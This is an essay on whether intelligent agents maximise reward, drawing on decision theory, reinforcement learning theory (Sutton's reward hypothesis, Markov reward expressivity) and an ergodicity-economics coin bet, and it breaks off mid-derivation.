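# Are intelligent agents reward maximisers? The case against maximisation, and the models that could replace it

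## What it means to say that an agent maximises reward

In the standard model used by economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, an intelligent agent picks the action with the highest expected reward. Much of finance rests on some version of this model, and so does reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from a numerical score. Critics object that capable agents do not divide their money, time and energy this way. Their leading example is investing in the stock market.

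Suppose an investor expects a return of 9% a year from one stock and 7% from another. If she splits her savings evenly between them, she can expect 8%. Every dollar she shifts to the first stock raises her expected return, so to maximise it she must put all her savings there. Few advisers would recommend this. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, pointed out that under a rule of maximising expected return, no diversified portfolio is better than every undiversified one. Since investors do diversify, and sensibly, he rejected the rule both as a description of what they do and as advice to them. He proposed instead that investors treat expected return as desirable and variance, a measure of how widely returns spread around their average, as undesirable.

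The investor who diversifies may therefore be failing to maximise reward, or she may be maximising something other than expected money. The answer depends largely on what "maximise" and "reward" mean.

### The parts of the model

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, defines the agent as whatever learns and makes decisions, and the environment as everything outside it. At each time step $t$, the agent observes a state $S_t$ and takes an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$, a single number for how good that outcome or moment of experience is for the agent. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, where $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

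The quantity to maximise is the sum of all the rewards still to come, usually with a discount on the later ones:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10 instead of infinity. Chance affects what the agent receives, so no policy guarantees a particular sum. The standard objective is therefore the expected value of the sum, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t]$, which is the average of the possible sums weighted by their probabilities. An agent maximises reward in the exact sense when no other policy would give it a higher expected value.

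One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans. It earns +1 for each can, −3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it, and nothing for going to the charger. When its battery is low, the robot may still do best by recharging, because it can then collect more cans. The book's opening chapter, *Introduction*, separates reward from value, which is the total reward an agent can expect from a state onwards. Turning down reward today, as people do when they pay into a pension, is therefore not by itself evidence against the model.

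Economists more often work with utility. Buchak observes in *Decision Theory* that most people would rather have 100 dollars for certain than an even chance of 50 or 150, and this does not seem irrational, though the gamble's expected value is also 100 dollars. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the satisfaction that money brings instead of the money itself, and took satisfaction to grow with the logarithm of a person's total wealth. On that scale, the gamble is worth about 87 dollars to somebody who owns nothing else.

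The modern definition instead derives utility from choices. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if a person's preferences over gambles obey certain consistency axioms, outcomes can be assigned numbers, called utilities, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Buchak adds that philosophers disagree about whether these numbers correspond to anything in the mind, such as strength of desire, or are only a convenient way to write the preferences down. A programmer writes down a robot's reward before the robot does anything, whereas an economist can infer a person's utilities after watching the person choose. This difference matters for the case against maximisation because it is much harder to show that someone fails to maximise a quantity inferred from their own choices.

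### Four claims in one sentence

"Agents maximise reward" can mean at least four things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

- Agents behave as if they maximise. This is a claim about choices alone. An as-if model predicts behaviour without claiming that the agent performs the calculation in it, so an investor who copies her cautious mother's portfolio might fit it perfectly.
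- Agents compute a maximum. Here the claim is about what goes on inside, and the mother's imitator is a counterexample even if her portfolio is ideal.
- Agents ought to maximise. An investor who panics and sells at the bottom of a crash does not refute this. She is the person it criticises.
- A maximising model is useful. It can be useful and false, for instance as a benchmark that shows how far real investors fall short.

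Buchak draws a related distinction between uses of decision theory. Philosophers use it to say how people should act and to interpret what a person's actions reveal about their beliefs and desires, while psychologists use it to describe behaviour. The interpretive use is hard to combine with a test of the model, because anyone who works out what the investor wants by supposing that she maximises has already assumed what the test is meant to check.

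The claim about what agents ought to do can itself be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, the investor should take the utilities she has and maximise their expected value. On the wide reading, her choices need only maximise the expected value of some utility function, which is equivalent to obeying the axioms. The wide reading requires only consistency, so it permits a saver to keep everything in cash, provided that her other choices are consistent with that one.

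### Best, or merely unbeaten

A ranking by reward also presupposes that the agent can compare any two options, and people often cannot. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, pointed out that a person may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, therefore distinguished two standards. A person optimises by choosing an option at least as good as every alternative. A person maximises, in Sen's rather special use of the word, by choosing an option that no available alternative beats. Gray, in *Optimization and Maximization*, writes the set of unbeaten options as

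$$M(S,\succ) = \{x \in S \mid \text{for all } y \in S,\; y \not\succ x\}$$

where $S$ is the set of available options and $y \succ x$ means that the person strictly prefers $y$ to $x$.

Gray's example has three options: saving a human life, winning a sum of money, and winning a somewhat larger sum. Suppose that a person prefers the larger sum to the smaller but cannot rank either against saving the life. Then no option is best, because none is at least as good as both of the others. But the person prefers nothing to saving the life or to winning the larger sum, so they can choose either without going against a preference, and only choosing the smaller sum would be a mistake.

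This differs from a tie. If the person valued the life and the smaller sum exactly equally, they would prefer a slightly larger sum to the life, and here they do not. Single numbers cannot represent this pattern, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. An agent with a single expected reward for each option can therefore rank every pair of options, and for that agent the "best" options and the "unbeaten" options are the same. An investor who cannot rank a bigger pension against helping her daughter buy a house might choose well by Sen's standard without maximising any single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists incommensurable goods of this kind among four major challenges to expected utility theory, along with infinite value, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion.

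### The objection and four replies

The case against maximisation is short enough to set out as premises:

1. A reward maximiser picks the allocation of money, time or energy with the highest expected reward.
2. Capable agents often do not pick that allocation.
3. Therefore capable agents are often not reward maximisers.

The conclusion follows as long as "reward" means the same thing in both premises. If it means money, premise 2 is clearly true of investors, but the argument shows only that they do not maximise expected money, which Markowitz had already said. If it means whatever the agent cares about, the conclusion is much more interesting, but premise 2 is much harder to establish. A defender of the model has four replies.

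The critic may have misidentified the reward. Our investor wants a secure old age, and a portfolio that serves that goal well can look timid when the critic measures it in dollars. Critics often do make this mistake, but anyone who adjusts the reward after each choice can make it fit any behaviour. This reply to the critic is therefore informative only if a reward that fits some of the investor's choices also predicts others.

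Or the critic may have left out a cost. Comparing a thousand companies takes time that the investor could spend on other things. Once the critic counts that time, a cheap fund that the investor never looks at may be her best choice.

A third reply is that the investor may be maximising over rules rather than individual portfolios. No one can work out the best portfolio for every possible future, so perhaps she follows the best rule she is able to run, such as dividing her money equally among a few funds. The portfolio she ends up with need not be the best one available.

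Finally, she may have made a mistake. Anyone who says this gives up the claim that she behaves as if she maximises, at least on this occasion, but keeps the claim that she ought to maximise.

None of the four covers satisficing, in which an agent takes the first option that is good enough and never looks for a maximum. An observer who sees only the final portfolio may not be able to tell a satisficer from a maximiser that accounts for the time and effort of searching.

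### Sutton's single number

AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) is an early conversation on these questions between Sutton and Stephen José Hanson, a psychologist at Rutgers University. Sutton had recently published *Reward is enough* with David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. The paper proposed that perception, language, social skill and the other abilities that make up intelligence could all arise from an agent's pursuit of a single reward. Sutton told Hanson that "maybe we are just reward maximisers", very complicated ones in a very complicated world.

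In Sutton's example, a person wants money, a big car, a house and good relationships, then discovers that the fancy car would leave too little for a nice place to live. Sutton saw this as a choice between strategies for one goal, reward, even though it looks like a choice between goals. He granted that a good home life and a good working life can seem incomparable, but answered that people are good at making such trade-offs. Sen's point about unfinished judgement counts against this answer. People have to choose something, so making a choice does not show that they had ranked the options.

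Hanson replied with an anecdote about what he called the free food effect. He said that in the 1970s, an experimenter whose animals were pressing a lever for food put a bowl of free food at the back of the box. The animals ignored it and kept pressing. When the experimenter locked the lever, they ate a little from the bowl, then went straight back to check whether the lever worked again. Hanson gave no numbers, but he took the effect to suggest that reward has many dimensions. Sutton answered that "we don't know what our rewards are" and that they probably include intrinsic motivation, such as the value of coming to understand the world. He said he would keep the idea that reward is a single number as his null hypothesis for as long as he could.

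That is a very pure form of the misidentified-reward reply. But evidence should be able to overturn a null hypothesis, and Sutton did not say what evidence would overturn this one. When Hanson complained that the paper should have explained how agents build models of the world, Sutton replied that it was about the problem, not methods of solving it. So evidence that people don't do calculations in their heads would not count against his position.

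### Glukhov's critique and choices made once

*Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) directly answers the paper by Silver, Sutton and their colleagues. Vacslav Glukhov, who worked in AI research at the bank JPMorgan Chase, takes several of his examples from economic life. He argues that the typical innovator can expect a negligible or even slightly negative reward, because most of the gains from innovation go to the rest of society. He also argues that crime persists even though other work pays far better over a lifetime. Glukhov objects to making the entrepreneur's total reward positive by adding "calling" and "personal fulfillment" to it, because it then becomes impossible to say what entrepreneurs maximise, or how they could know that they are maximising it.

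Glukhov also asks how a person could obtain the reward function. They would have to compute it beforehand, which uncertainty makes impossible in all but trivial cases, or learn it by repetition, and few people found enough companies to separate their skill from their luck. People rely instead on rules of thumb, norms and habits, and on commitments that they keep even when the rewards so far give them reason to stop. This is a good argument against the claim that people *compute* a maximum. It is weaker against the claim that they act as if they did, partly because Glukhov gives no figures for what innovators or criminals earn, and partly because a habit can produce the same choices as a calculation. He accepts that the wealth-maximising agent is a useful tool for reasoning about some behaviour.

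Glukhov describes foresight as the ability of an intelligent agent to set itself a goal, such as driving from Palo Alto to San Francisco by 17:00 or increasing the value of its retirement fund, and to plan for it. To grow the fund, the agent can choose among stocks and government, corporate or municipal bonds, and it compares their advantages and disadvantages in a mental model of the world before it acts. Glukhov contrasts this with standard reinforcement learning, which he regards as closer to reflex. The contrast is too sharp, because Sutton and Barto's textbook includes methods that use a model of the environment to consider possible futures before the agent experiences them, which is very nearly what the retirement saver does. An agent can compare stocks with bonds in its head and still be looking for the highest expected reward.

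Glukhov's more serious point is that maximising an expected value could work if the agent gets many chances to make the same decision in the same circumstances, but "expectations do not work" when it makes a choice only once. For example, a saver retires only once. If her one stock collapses the year before, an excellent average result across a thousand savers like her does not help her.

Glukhov's objection succeeds against one traditional argument for expected value. Buchak describes this argument as saying that the average result of a repeated gamble approaches its expected value over the long run, but a saver has only one retirement. Nor can she get the same protection by spreading her money over many stocks, because, as Markowitz noted, their returns move together too much for the variance to disappear. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't rely on repetition. They concern whether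 a person's preferences are consistent, which can be judged even if she faces a gamble only once. The axioms also don't support maximising expected *money*, since they allow the saver to care about a ruined retirement as much as she likes. To show that maximising expected utility fails for her too, Glukhov would have to say which of the axioms she may reasonably break.

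## Arguments that every goal can be written as a reward

Glukhov was attacking the idea that all of intelligence serves reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this idea with two examples. The first is a squirrel whose reward is satiation, defined as negative hunger. To stay fed, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them, remember the hiding places and bluff about them so that the nuts aren't stolen. It needs no separate goals for perception, memory or social intelligence, because each of these helps it to eat. The second example is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. A person could supply the reward by inspecting the kitchen now and then. The robot will do better if it can tell dirty utensils from clean ones, predict a mess from what people are saying and encourage small children to make less mess.

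The best evidence in the paper is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every earlier move. Previous researchers had mostly studied openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaZero learned them all together and discovered new opening sequences. But Go has an undisputed winner, and Silver and his co-authors acknowledge that extending the argument to squirrels and people is conjecture. They also expect the choice of reward to matter little, since a squirrel that minimised pain or maximised its survival time would need much the same skills.

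Sutton's reward hypothesis, which dates from 2004, is a different claim. It holds that everything people mean by a goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Silver and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing the two claims, and either could be true without the other. A squirrel could become clever by pursuing food even if some human goals can't be written as rewards. It's also possible that every goal can be written as a reward but that agents pursuing those rewards stay stupid. The case against maximisation mostly concerns the reward hypothesis, because an investor whose goals can't be expressed as a single number isn't maximising reward, however clever she is.

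### Four conditions on a preference

To test the reward hypothesis, somebody first has to say what a goal is. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, meaning sequences of everything that the agent observes and does, and over gambles between histories. They can then ask which preferences a reward is able to express. Most of the answer comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms:

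- **Completeness.** The agent can compare any two gambles. It prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to the same coin with a banana on heads.
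- **Continuity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Obeying these axioms is equivalent to maximising the expected value of some utility function. The central step in von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof is to measure utility using gambles. Suppose a saver prefers a comfortable old age to a modest one, and a modest one to a ruined one. We can assign comfort a utility of 1 and ruin a utility of 0. By continuity, there is some gamble between comfort and ruin she considers exactly as good as a modest old age. If that gamble gives her a 90% chance of comfort and a 10% chance of ruin, a modest old age has a utility of 0.9.

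Now she faces a coin toss between a comfortable old age and a modest one. By independence, she can replace "modest" with the gamble she considers equally good, so the coin toss becomes a 95% chance of comfort. Its utility is 0.95, the average of 1 and 0.9. The averaging follows from the consistency of her preferences, so it doesn't have to be assumed.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves her preferences unchanged. For this reason, Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences it stands for. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that, without chance, complete and transitive preferences over a countable set of outcomes always have a utility function. The theorem's other two assumptions, independence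 and continuity, are needed to handle gambles, which make up nearly all of an investor's choices.

### Money pumps

The traditional defence of the axioms is that anyone who breaks them will lose money and get nothing in return. Suppose an investor prefers fund A to fund B, B to C, and C to A, which breaks transitivity. She holds A, and a broker offers her C in exchange for A and a dollar. She accepts because she prefers C. She then pays a dollar to move from C to B, and another to move from B to A. She now owns what she started with and is three dollars poorer, and the broker can repeat the trades. Philosophers call this a money pump.

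People whose preferences violate independence can lose money in a similar way. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, but prefers the banana coin to the apple coin. She holds the apple coin and pays a small fee to exchange it for the banana coin. If it lands heads, she pays again to exchange her banana for an apple. If it lands tails, she gets chocolate. Either way, she ends up with what the apple coin would have given her, minus one or two fees.

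These arguments are weaker than they look, because money pumps work only on people who judge each trade on its own and never look ahead or back. The investor could foresee the broker's third offer and refuse the first, and the fruit lover could decide in advance to keep the banana. This weakness hardly affects the case for transitivity, since it is difficult to see what goal someone with circular preferences could be pursuing.

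Completeness is much easier to doubt. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without completeness because he thought the axiom demands too much of people. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* raises the worry that an agent with incomplete preferences may have no way to decide between two actions. Sen's answer is that the agent can take any option that no other option beats.

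That freedom creates its own money pump. Suppose the investor has a pension of $30,000 a year and cannot rank her daughter's house against either that pension or one of $29,000. She could swap the larger pension for the house, then the house for the smaller pension. Neither swap goes against her preferences, yet she ends up with something she considers worse than what she had. She can protect herself by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already given up, but her choices then depend on what she gave up earlier as well as on her current options.

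The best-known objection to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais in 1953. Many people would rather have a million dollars for certain than an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people would rather have a 10% chance of five million than an 11% chance of one million. If $u(x)$ is the utility of $x$ million dollars, the first choice requires

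$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function fits both. The options in the first pair share an 89% chance of a million. Turn that shared part into an 89% chance of nothing, and the result is the second pair. According to the independence axiom, a part that both options share should make no difference.

Bowling and colleagues respond to such experiments by distinguishing what people want from how they behave when they pursue it. This is a fair reply if the choices are mistakes, but it is less convincing if a person sees the pattern and stands by it, perhaps because getting nothing would hurt much more after she had refused a guaranteed million. A defender of the axiom can count that regret as part of the outcome, so that "nothing" in the first pair is worse than "nothing" in the second. This saves the axiom, but defenders could save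 almost any axiom if they could redescribe the outcomes whenever they needed to.

### Rewards without memory

Any agent that meets the four axioms already has a reward in a weak sense. Let the reward for a step $t$ that follows a history $h$ be the utility which that step adds:

$$r(t;h) = u(h\cdot t) - u(h)$$

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But each may depend on everything that has happened so far, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Rewards in reinforcement learning are usually Markov rewards, which depend only on the most recent step.

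Bowling and his co-authors found the extra condition that makes a Markov reward possible, and they call it temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Write $t\cdot A$ for the gamble A with the step $t$ placed in front of it. The condition is that adding the step multiplies the strength of any preference between A and B by a discount $\gamma(t)$, which lies between 0 and 1. They express strength of preference through gambles, where $\sim$ means that the agent is indifferent:

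$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

The easiest case to picture is $\gamma(t)=1$, where each side is an even gamble between two futures, one of which starts with the extra step. If the step is a dull Monday and the futures are a good holiday and a bad one, the agent doesn't mind which holiday the Monday comes before.

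Their theorem is that a Markov reward represents a preference exactly when the preference meets the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal $\gamma$-indifference. The utility of a history then has the familiar form

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

which is the reward for the first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. One direction of the proof takes only a line or two. Put $h$ in place of A and the empty history, with a utility of zero, in place of B. The condition turns into this equation, with $r(t)$ equal to the utility of the step alone. Bowling and his colleagues have also written the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The discount may differ from step to step, so the result covers more than the fixed discount rate of the textbook model. On this reading the reward hypothesis holds for the goals that meet five conditions and fails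 for all others.

### Two streets and a car

Some very ordinary tasks break the fifth condition. Suppose a driverless car on a private estate goes along one street and then a second. The owner doesn't care whether it keeps left or right, as long as it keeps to the same side on both. So of the four possible policies, only left–left and right–right are acceptable.

Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards for the car's choice on the first and second streets. The car reaches the second street whatever it does on the first. For left–left to beat left–right, the owner needs

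$$r_1(L) + \gamma r_2(L) > r_1(L) + \gamma r_2(R)$$

The first term is the same on both sides, so $r_2(L)$ must be greater than $r_2(R)$. For right–right to beat right–left, she needs

$$r_1(R) + \gamma r_2(R) > r_1(R) + \gamma r_2(L)$$

and so $r_2(R)$ must be greater than $r_2(L)$. Keeping left on the second street would have to be worth both more and less than keeping right. No Markov reward can do this.

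This limit comes from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). In the paper's two-state example, the acceptable policies take a different action in each state, and swapping the names of the actions in the second state gives the car example. Abel and colleagues also mention a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. To see how common such tasks are, they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. The experiment shows that the two-street example isn't an isolated case, but it gives little idea of how often an engineer would run into the problem, because real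 tasks aren't random sets of policies.

The owner prefers the car to keep left on the second street if it kept left on the first, and to keep right if it kept right on the first. Under temporal $\gamma$-indifference, an earlier step can weaken or erase a later preference but cannot reverse it.

This is easy to fix if the state on the second street includes the side the car took on the first, because the owner can then give a reward of 1 for matching it. The car needs to remember only one fact here, but in general the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Abel and colleagues therefore doubt that rewards based on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning.

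Investors face this difficulty if they dislike variance, as Markowitz assumed. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses whether to take 0 or 1 more. If both results are equally likely, always taking 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5. Choosing the opposite of the first result always gives a total of 1. An agent that dislikes variance enough will prefer the second plan, but it must remember the first result to carry it out. Once the state includes that result, a Markov reward can express the plan. So a defender of the reward hypothesis can usually answer an objection about memory if the state contains whatever the goal depends on.

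### Goals that conflict

An investor's goals of income, safety and family can conflict, and a single reward has to combine them. Silver and colleagues suggest that it can represent a weighted combination. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object that some reasonable compromises don't score highest under any weights. For example, one plan might score 10 for income and 0 for safety, another 0 and 10, and a third 4 and 4. If the weights add up to 1, the better of the two extreme plans always scores at least 5, while the compromise scores 4. An investor who can't bear to fail badly at either goal would still choose the compromise.

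This is a good argument against weighted sums, but it doesn't rule out a single-number utility. If the investor's utility is the lower of her two scores, the compromise has a utility of 4 and the extremes have a utility of 0. When the scores build up over time, however, the lower of the two running totals is not a sum of separate rewards for each step. She can deal with this by keeping both totals in the state, as in the car example.

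Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. An animal must respond to pain at once but can put off responding to hunger for hours or days, and the value its brain places on food relative to water changes with the state of its body. They conclude that one reward signal could not combine these drives. But a single number can reflect the changing values of food and water if it depends on how hungry and thirsty the animal is. They also consider that an agent with one reward might develop several internal ones, much as evolution gave animals many drives. They answer that engineers would find it more practical to build in several rewards from the start, but this is a claim about design and doesn't count against the reward hypothesis.

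Some priorities cannot be expressed as a single number. If safety comes strictly first, the agent compares two plans by safety and looks at income only when they are equally safe. This ordering is called lexicographic, because a dictionary likewise orders words by the second letter only when the first letters match. It breaks continuity, because the agent will not accept any chance of ruin, however small, in exchange for more income. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that an agent which meets the other three axioms still maximises expected utility, but its utility may be a list of numbers in order of priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to rewards that arrive step by step. It also gives an axiom, Safety First, under which any gamble with some chance of an unsafe outcome is worse than every safe gamble. In the simplest case, two numbers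 are then enough, one for safety and one for everything else.

Few people have priorities this strict. Someone who did would give up any amount of comfort to make disaster one in a billion less likely, and could hardly cross a road to buy a newspaper. A large finite penalty for disaster leads to the same choices if the list of plans is limited. Suppose plans of unequal safety always differ by at least 0.1 in their probability of disaster, and at most 100 units of other reward are at stake. Any penalty above 1,000 then puts safety first. But if somebody adds a plan that differs by only 0.01, the penalty may have to rise above 10,000. Abel and his co-authors proved a similar result about tasks in general, that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

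A fixed limit on risk can break independence. Suppose a saver wants the highest expected return but accepts at most a 5% chance of ruin. She turns down a portfolio that returns 9% with a 10% chance of ruin, and takes one that returns 6% with a 4% chance. Now let a coin toss decide whether she gets her chosen portfolio or cash, which returns 2% and cannot ruin her. If she chooses the riskier portfolio, her overall chance of ruin is 5% and her expected return is 5.5%. If she chooses the safer one, her chance of ruin is 2% and her expected return is 4%. Both are now within her limit, so she switches to the riskier portfolio, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure and conclude that goals with such limits fall outside their definition of a rational goal. The saver might reasonably answer that regulators and pension trustees often set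 limits like hers. Still, it is odd that a coin toss should make her choose the riskier portfolio, and she could avoid this by subtracting a penalty for the risk of ruin from the expected return instead of capping that risk.

Several rewards can also express the goal of keeping the car on the same side of both streets. One score gives a point for keeping right on the first street and a point for keeping left on the second. The other gives a point for each of the opposite choices. A car that stays on one side earns 1 on both scores, and a car that switches earns 2 on one and 0 on the other, so the owner can ask for at least 1 on each. Miura proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that several Markov rewards together can characterise any set of policies that involve no random choices. Bowling and colleagues note that the resulting preferences break at least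 one of their axioms. A defender who accepts several rewards has therefore given up Sutton's single number, though the agent may still be maximising something.

### A reward for whatever the agent does

If defenders may add information to the state and choose the reward freely, they can fit a reward to almost any behaviour. They can make any policy optimal by giving the agent a reward of 1 whenever it does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that this works for every policy in every standard environment, using rewards of 0 and −1. By this method, an investor who always buys high and sells low is a perfect reward maximiser, and so is a stone that is rewarded for lying still.

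The proof is consistent with the result about the two streets. An owner can easily write a reward that makes "always keep left" the best policy, but she cannot write one that makes left–left and right–right both better than the two policies that switch sides.

Silver and colleagues recognise that someone could produce any behaviour by choosing a reward for that purpose. They make a much stronger claim, that intelligence will arise from many different rewards with practical purposes, without anybody designing a reward for each ability. This claim can be tested. If a simulated squirrel rewarded only for food never learned to remember where it hid its nuts, that would be evidence against it. But the claim doesn't justify concluding, from watching a real squirrel or a real investor, that it must be maximising some reward.

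Such an observer also has to decide how competent the agent is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) treats behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns rewards into actions. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. An investor who sells at the bottom of a crash may be trying to make money and doing it badly, or she may be competently pursuing the goal of getting rid of her shares. Her choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and according to the paper, a general preference for simpler explanations isn't enough to decide either.

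Whether an agent breaks the axioms, and so might be an exception to the argument, depends on what counts as an outcome. The investor who trades in circles looks inconsistent if the outcomes are funds A, B and C. But if "holding A after giving up B" and "holding A from the start" are different outcomes, she has never reversed a preference, and perhaps she just enjoys trading. Counting regret as part of the outcomes in Allais's gambles removes the inconsistency there too.

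So a reward can explain an investor's behaviour only if somebody can establish what it is without looking at that behaviour. A program's written reward meets this condition, although a trained system may not pursue it. A person's reward is harder to establish. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) describes the problem this creates for comparing human and artificial intelligence by reward. An external reward, such as the score in a puzzle game, is easy to measure, but a human player may give up points to have more fun. An internal reward, such as the fun itself, is closer to what the player wants, but nobody can measure it well. Investment returns are also easy to measure, but an investor may give some up for something else they want.

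### Where an animal's reward comes from

Biology offers some hope of identifying the reward independently of an animal's choices, because scientists can measure how hungry or thirsty the animal is before it chooses. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, start from what they call the reward paradox. Nothing in nature gives an animal rewards the way a video game gives its player points. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace are sensations, and the animal has to work out what they are worth. Evolution may have fixed the value of a few basic things in advance, but that doesn't easily explain why a hamburger is worth less to somebody who is nervous before an exam, or to a committed vegetarian.

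They propose that animals and people carry setpoints, which are desired levels of things like food, water and warmth, and in people also of money or social status. Let $\delta_t$ be the distance between the agent's current state and its setpoints at time $t$, with all the needs combined. The reward is the amount by which that distance shrinks:

$$R_{t+1} = \delta_t - \delta_{t+1}$$

Suppose that an animal is 3 units short of both food and water, and that its reward is the reduction in its straight-line distance from its setpoints, with the two needs as axes. It starts about 4.2 units away. One unit of each brings it to about 2.8, for a reward of 1.4. Two units of food alone bring it only to about 3.2, for a reward of 1.1. The animal therefore prefers the mixture, and food becomes less valuable to it as it eats more.

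Juechems and Summerfield present this as an alternative to maximising reward, since the agent is trying to reach a state rather than accumulate a quantity. But an agent that ends up as close as it can to its setpoints also maximises the sum of these rewards, because the undiscounted sum equals the starting distance minus the final distance. The difference from the usual picture is that this sum has an upper limit. Once the agent has reached every setpoint, more of anything has zero or negative value to it.

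They tested the idea on people with a game about a virtual zoo. On each turn, players chose between offers of lions and elephants, and their pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. Their choices reflected both the size of the offers and the existing imbalance. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how far each choice restored the balance, regardless of the total number of animals. The brain data are suggestive, but the choices are weak evidence for setpoints. The rules paid players for balance, so somebody who cared only about money would have played in much the same way.

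Older experiments count against a theory built on needs alone. Animals go on eating after an experimenter puts food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals will drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no nutritional value. Juechems and Summerfield accept that liking alone drives some behaviour, such as taking an extra bite of dessert when already full. They could add a setpoint for sweetness, but unless somebody could measure it before the animal drank, it would explain the drinking no better than a reward for staying still explains why a stone doesn't move.

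## Why maximising expected money is a bad way to invest

Money is a natural candidate for an investor's reward because, unlike an animal's liking for sweetness, her wealth is easy to measure before she chooses anything. But if she maximises her expected money, she can be almost certain to lose nearly all of it, as the example of a single repeated bet shows.

The bet is the main example in *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019) by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round, the investor tosses a fair coin. She gains 50% of her stake on heads and loses 40% of it on tails. Suppose she starts with $100 and stakes everything each round. The average of a 50% gain and a 40% loss is a 5% gain, so her expected wealth grows by 5% a round.

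After two rounds she has $225 if both tosses were heads, $36 if both were tails, and $90 if she got one of each, in either order. The average of the four equally likely results is $110.25, the same as two gains of 5%. Yet she has lost money in three cases out of four. One head and one tail multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Over many rounds she gets about as many heads as tails, so her wealth is typically multiplied by $\sqrt{0.9}\approx 0.95$ each round, a loss of about 5%.

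After 100 rounds, her expected wealth is about 131 times her starting $100, or a little over $13,000, but her median wealth is 52 cents. She needs at least 56 heads to come out ahead, and the chance of that is about 14%. More than half of the expected value comes from runs with 71 heads or more, which turn her $100 into roughly $117 million or more but happen only about once in 60,000 attempts.

*The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics* (Collins, 2024) simulated 10,000 people who took the bet 100 times. The median outcome was again 52 cents, and 86% lost money. The average was $22,303, higher than the expected value, because one person ended up with 53% of all the money.

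An investor who cared only about expected money would borrow to stake more than her entire wealth. If a broker offers her interest-free loans, each borrowed dollar she stakes adds five cents to her expected wealth every round, so she should borrow as much as the broker will lend. If she stakes two and a half times her wealth, her expected wealth grows by 12.5% a round, but the first tail ruins her. Her chance of surviving 100 rounds is then less than one in $10^{30}$, yet she would still want a bigger loan because it would raise her expected wealth further. The same argument holds at any interest rate below 5% a round. By the same rule, anyone who expects shares to return 7% a year and can borrow at 5% should borrow without limit to buy them.

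### How much to stake

The investor can do better by staking only part of her wealth. Let $f$ be the fraction she stakes each round. Heads then multiplies her wealth by $1+0.5f$ and tails multiplies it by $1-0.4f$. If she gets $h$ heads in $n$ rounds, her wealth goes from $W_0$ to

$$W_n = W_0\,(1+0.5f)^h\,(1-0.4f)^{n-h}$$

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and dividing by $n$ gives the average growth per round:

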